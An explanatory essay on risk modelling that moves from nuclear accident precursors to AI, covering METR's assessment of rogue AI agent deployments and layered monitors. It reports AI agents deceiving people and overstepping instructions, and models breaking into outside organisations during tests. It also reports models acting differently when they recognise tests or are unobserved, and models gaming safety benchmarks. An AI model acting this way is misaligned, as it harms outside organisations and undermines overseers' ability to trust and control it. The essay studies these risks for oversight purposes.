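Suppose 400 reactor-years pass without an accident but produce one precursor with a 1 in 10 chance of core damage, five with a 1 in 100 chance each and twenty with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. Together the precursors count as 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17 accidents, or about one per 2,400 reactor-years.

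Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the programme's estimate for 1969 to 1979 was 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, nearly 50 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for a core melt. About half of the estimate came from one event, the Three Mile Island accident. The preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report warned that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. The Reactor Safety Study's figure falls within that range.

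The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 in 10,000, about a fourteenth as high. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and additional protection. The number of precursors had gone up, from about 15 a year to 29, partly because there were more reactors, so someone who only counted them would have thought the danger was growing.

By 2024 American reactors had run for more than 4,000 further reactor-years without severe core damage. At the 1970s rate, the chance of such a record would have been about 1 in 10,000, so that rate no longer applied. The chance would have been 53 per cent at the rate for 1980 and 1981, and 82 per cent at the Reactor Safety Study's rate. The record therefore isn't enough to tell which of the two lower rates is more accurate.

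Precursors provide some of the missing detail. The NRC calls an event significant if it had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. The latest one listed in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) dates from 2002, when Davis-Besse was found to have a badly corroded reactor lid, among other faults. The agency put the chance of core damage there at 6 in 1,000. Sattison cautions against reading trends from the programme's reports, because the programme's criteria and models kept changing. Even so, more than two decades without a significant precursor is encouraging, and better evidence than the lack of meltdowns alone.

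The programme works because detection is good. The law requires plants to report specified events, and NRC inspectors are permanently on site. Sattison calls compliance with the reporting rules "virtually absolute", a claim nobody could make about incident reporting by AI companies in 2026.

### Building such a model for AI

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as both writing out scenarios, each a chain of events from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely each step is and how bad the result would be. They found that AI researchers usually did one without the other. For example, companies measured what their models could do, often without estimating who would misuse them, against whom and with what success.

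One formula they describe, from Anna Wisakanto and colleagues, has three steps:

Chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance of misuse if it exists × chance of harm if someone misuses it

If those chances are 50, 10 and 5 per cent, the result is 0.25 per cent. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying three unconditional probabilities could give a very different answer.

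Multiplying the average chance of completing each step of a cyberattack can underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has four steps, and nobody knows whether a new model is strong, with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. If the two are equally likely, the average chance for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying four of those gives 6 per cent. But a strong model completes all four steps 66 per cent of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the true chance is 33 per cent.

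Dependence can also make a system safer than it looks. If an attacker has three routes in and each works 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent if the routes are independent, but only 10 per cent if they all work or fail together.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume their uncertain quantities are independent and that this is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But estimating every dependence is a lot of work, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

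Risk estimates draw on three kinds of source, each with a weakness. Experiments and benchmarks can establish that a model has an ability but are little help in predicting how often people will use it to do harm. Incident records are incomplete and often don't show what the AI contributed. Expert judgement fills the gaps, but few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well.

Structured methods can make expert judgement less haphazard. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In another, cybersecurity specialists see the hardest tasks that an AI model can solve and estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. These methods limit the influence of outspoken colleagues and vague questions, but they can't do much when all the experts have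 based their views on the same benchmark.

Some researchers have language models answer in place of human experts, which is cheap and can give similar answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the same kind of system that creates the risk is also estimating it.

Risk models also omit some scenarios, because no one can list them all. If the scenarios in a model account for a third of the real risk, its total will be too low by a factor of three, even if every number in it is correct. Workshop participants therefore thought that many current methods give something closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

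### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious attempt to assess one such scenario is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR organised the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards).

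On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

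METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make it highly robust, so it would probably not have survived if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

METR's assessment is more informative than the absence of a known rogue deployment, because METR looked at the steps that would lead to one. But it is harder to score than a probability, since "plausibly" might mean 10 per cent to one reader and 60 per cent to another. Means and opportunity are also correlated, because a more capable agent will probably have more of both.

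METR acknowledges limits to its independence. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn without anyone being told, provided it did so before approving the release of its private information. Four companies took part to the end, and outsiders can't tell whether any others withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

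METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this affected the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can reasonably trust the broad finding, but they have less reason to assume the report includes every embarrassing detail.

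METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but none had appeared by early December. It did publish narrower work, such as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied solely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review but did neither.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much more access this time, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might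 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

None of this tests the May forecast directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) supports the forecast's premise that agents would keep getting more capable, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But how robust a rogue deployment could be also depends on the companies' safeguards, which several companies tightened after the summer's break-ins.

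### What the tests before release missed

METR, like any modeller, must rely partly on tests, and a system may behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic ran into this gap in 2026. After its models broke into outside organisations, the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misconduct this severe. It had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, including recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue.

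The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour from small samples would not have helped, because the behaviour was common in a situation that the event tree had left out.

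Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it does so, only the tests it fails to recognise are informative. With n clean tests, of which it recognises a share r, the rule of three becomes:

Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/(n × (1 − r))

For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent if the model recognises none of them and 1 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. Nobody can measure the share recognised, r, well, partly because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the break-in, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

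Tests can also overestimate risk, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse in a test than in real use. Two newer Claude models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in Anthropic's simulations, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be safer in real use than that figure suggests, but they might also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

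The researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a related doubt about companies' own safety benchmarks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that it is hard to tell whether training made models safer or just taught them to game the tests.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Given these gaps, a critic could fairly ask why anyone should put a number on the result. A figure such as 0.25 per cent looks like a measurement even when it comes from multiplying three guesses. Touzet and colleagues favour using numbers but warn that people give them too much weight, especially when they look precise. Some experts at the Jackson workshop were also sceptical of making models more detailed, because more branches need more guesses and the result can give "a false sense of accuracy".

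The nuclear record partly supports the critic. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of the Reactor Safety Study's inputs agreed with later experience to within a factor of ten, which they considered reasonable. But if three safeguards are each ten times more likely to fail than the analysts estimated, the chance that all three fail is 1,000 times higher than estimated. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but analysts can't count on that.

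An explicit model is still useful because people can see where to look for its mistakes. Engineers could check the 1975 study against real pumps, valves and operators, and they did, whereas the only way to correct the 1957 expert poll was to wait for accidents. A model can also support a decision even when its overall risk estimate is badly wrong. In the backup pump example, a second power supply is a better purchase than a fourth pump whether the common cause accounts for 1 per cent of failures or 10 per cent.

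A rough model is better than an unexplained hunch for choosing between safeguards. The critic has a stronger case when a government wants to use the model's total risk estimate to certify that something is safe enough. Certification requires an upper limit on the risk, and a model with missing scenarios can't provide one.

Other industries don't rely on probabilities alone for their worst cases. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires tests and measurements for certification and doesn't accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining probability estimates with guarantees of this kind for AI, but they accept that developers can't yet give those guarantees for models whose inner workings they don't understand.

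Developers can do more about the environment a model runs in. Anthropic believes its models' break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This safeguard works without an estimate of how the model will behave, but somebody has to check that it is in place.

The defence also assumes that companies state their models. According to Cotra, they don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could prove right or wrong. Until they do, their risk estimates will have many of the disadvantages of guesses, and the public won't get the main advantage of a model, which is that it can be tested.

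### How a record should change the estimate

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can fully validate a model of catastrophes until the events it was built to prevent have happened. But ordinary records can test parts of the model long before then, if they include what happened at each safeguard.

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 400 seriously harmful actions a year. An automatic filter misses 1 in 100, a second AI system checks those, and a person checks whatever is left and misses 1 in 100. The company is unsure about the second system. If it is independent of the filter, it misses 1 per cent of what the filter missed. If the two share a weakness, it misses 20 per cent. The company gives the shared weakness a 20 per cent chance, so it expects the second system to miss 4.8 per cent on average:

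Expected incidents per year = 400 × 0.01 × 0.048 × 0.01 = 0.0019

That is one incident in about 520 years. During the year the filter misses four actions, as expected, and the person catches anything that gets past the second system, so there are no incidents. The company's conclusion should depend on how the second system handled those four actions.

| | Incidents | Chance of a shared weakness | Expected incidents per year |
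|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year | | 20 per cent | 0.0019 |
| Second system catches all four | 0 | 10 per cent | 0.0011 |
| Second system misses one | 0 | 73 per cent | 0.0059 |

The second system has a 41 per cent chance of missing exactly one of the four if the systems share a weakness, and a 4 per cent chance if they don't. A single miss therefore triples the estimated risk, even though no incident occurred that year. If the second system catches all four, the estimate falls by about 40 per cent.

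If an agent causes harm through a system that no branch includes, changing the existing probabilities is not enough. The company should add the new route and assume it has probably missed others. Anthropic has added the missing kind of exercise to its tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

A modeller also has to decide which incidents at other companies are relevant. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new AI product with 2,034 past incidents, using features such as the product's users and setting. Its suggestions were judged better than a generic method's in 86 per cent of comparisons. A language model did most of the judging, so the result doesn't show that the chosen incidents predict what will go wrong. The tool is more useful for suggesting scenarios than for estimating probabilities.

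Participants at the Jackson workshop generally agreed that risk models should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Their examples included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. A company that revised its risk model only each January would have kept its old assumptions for five months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.
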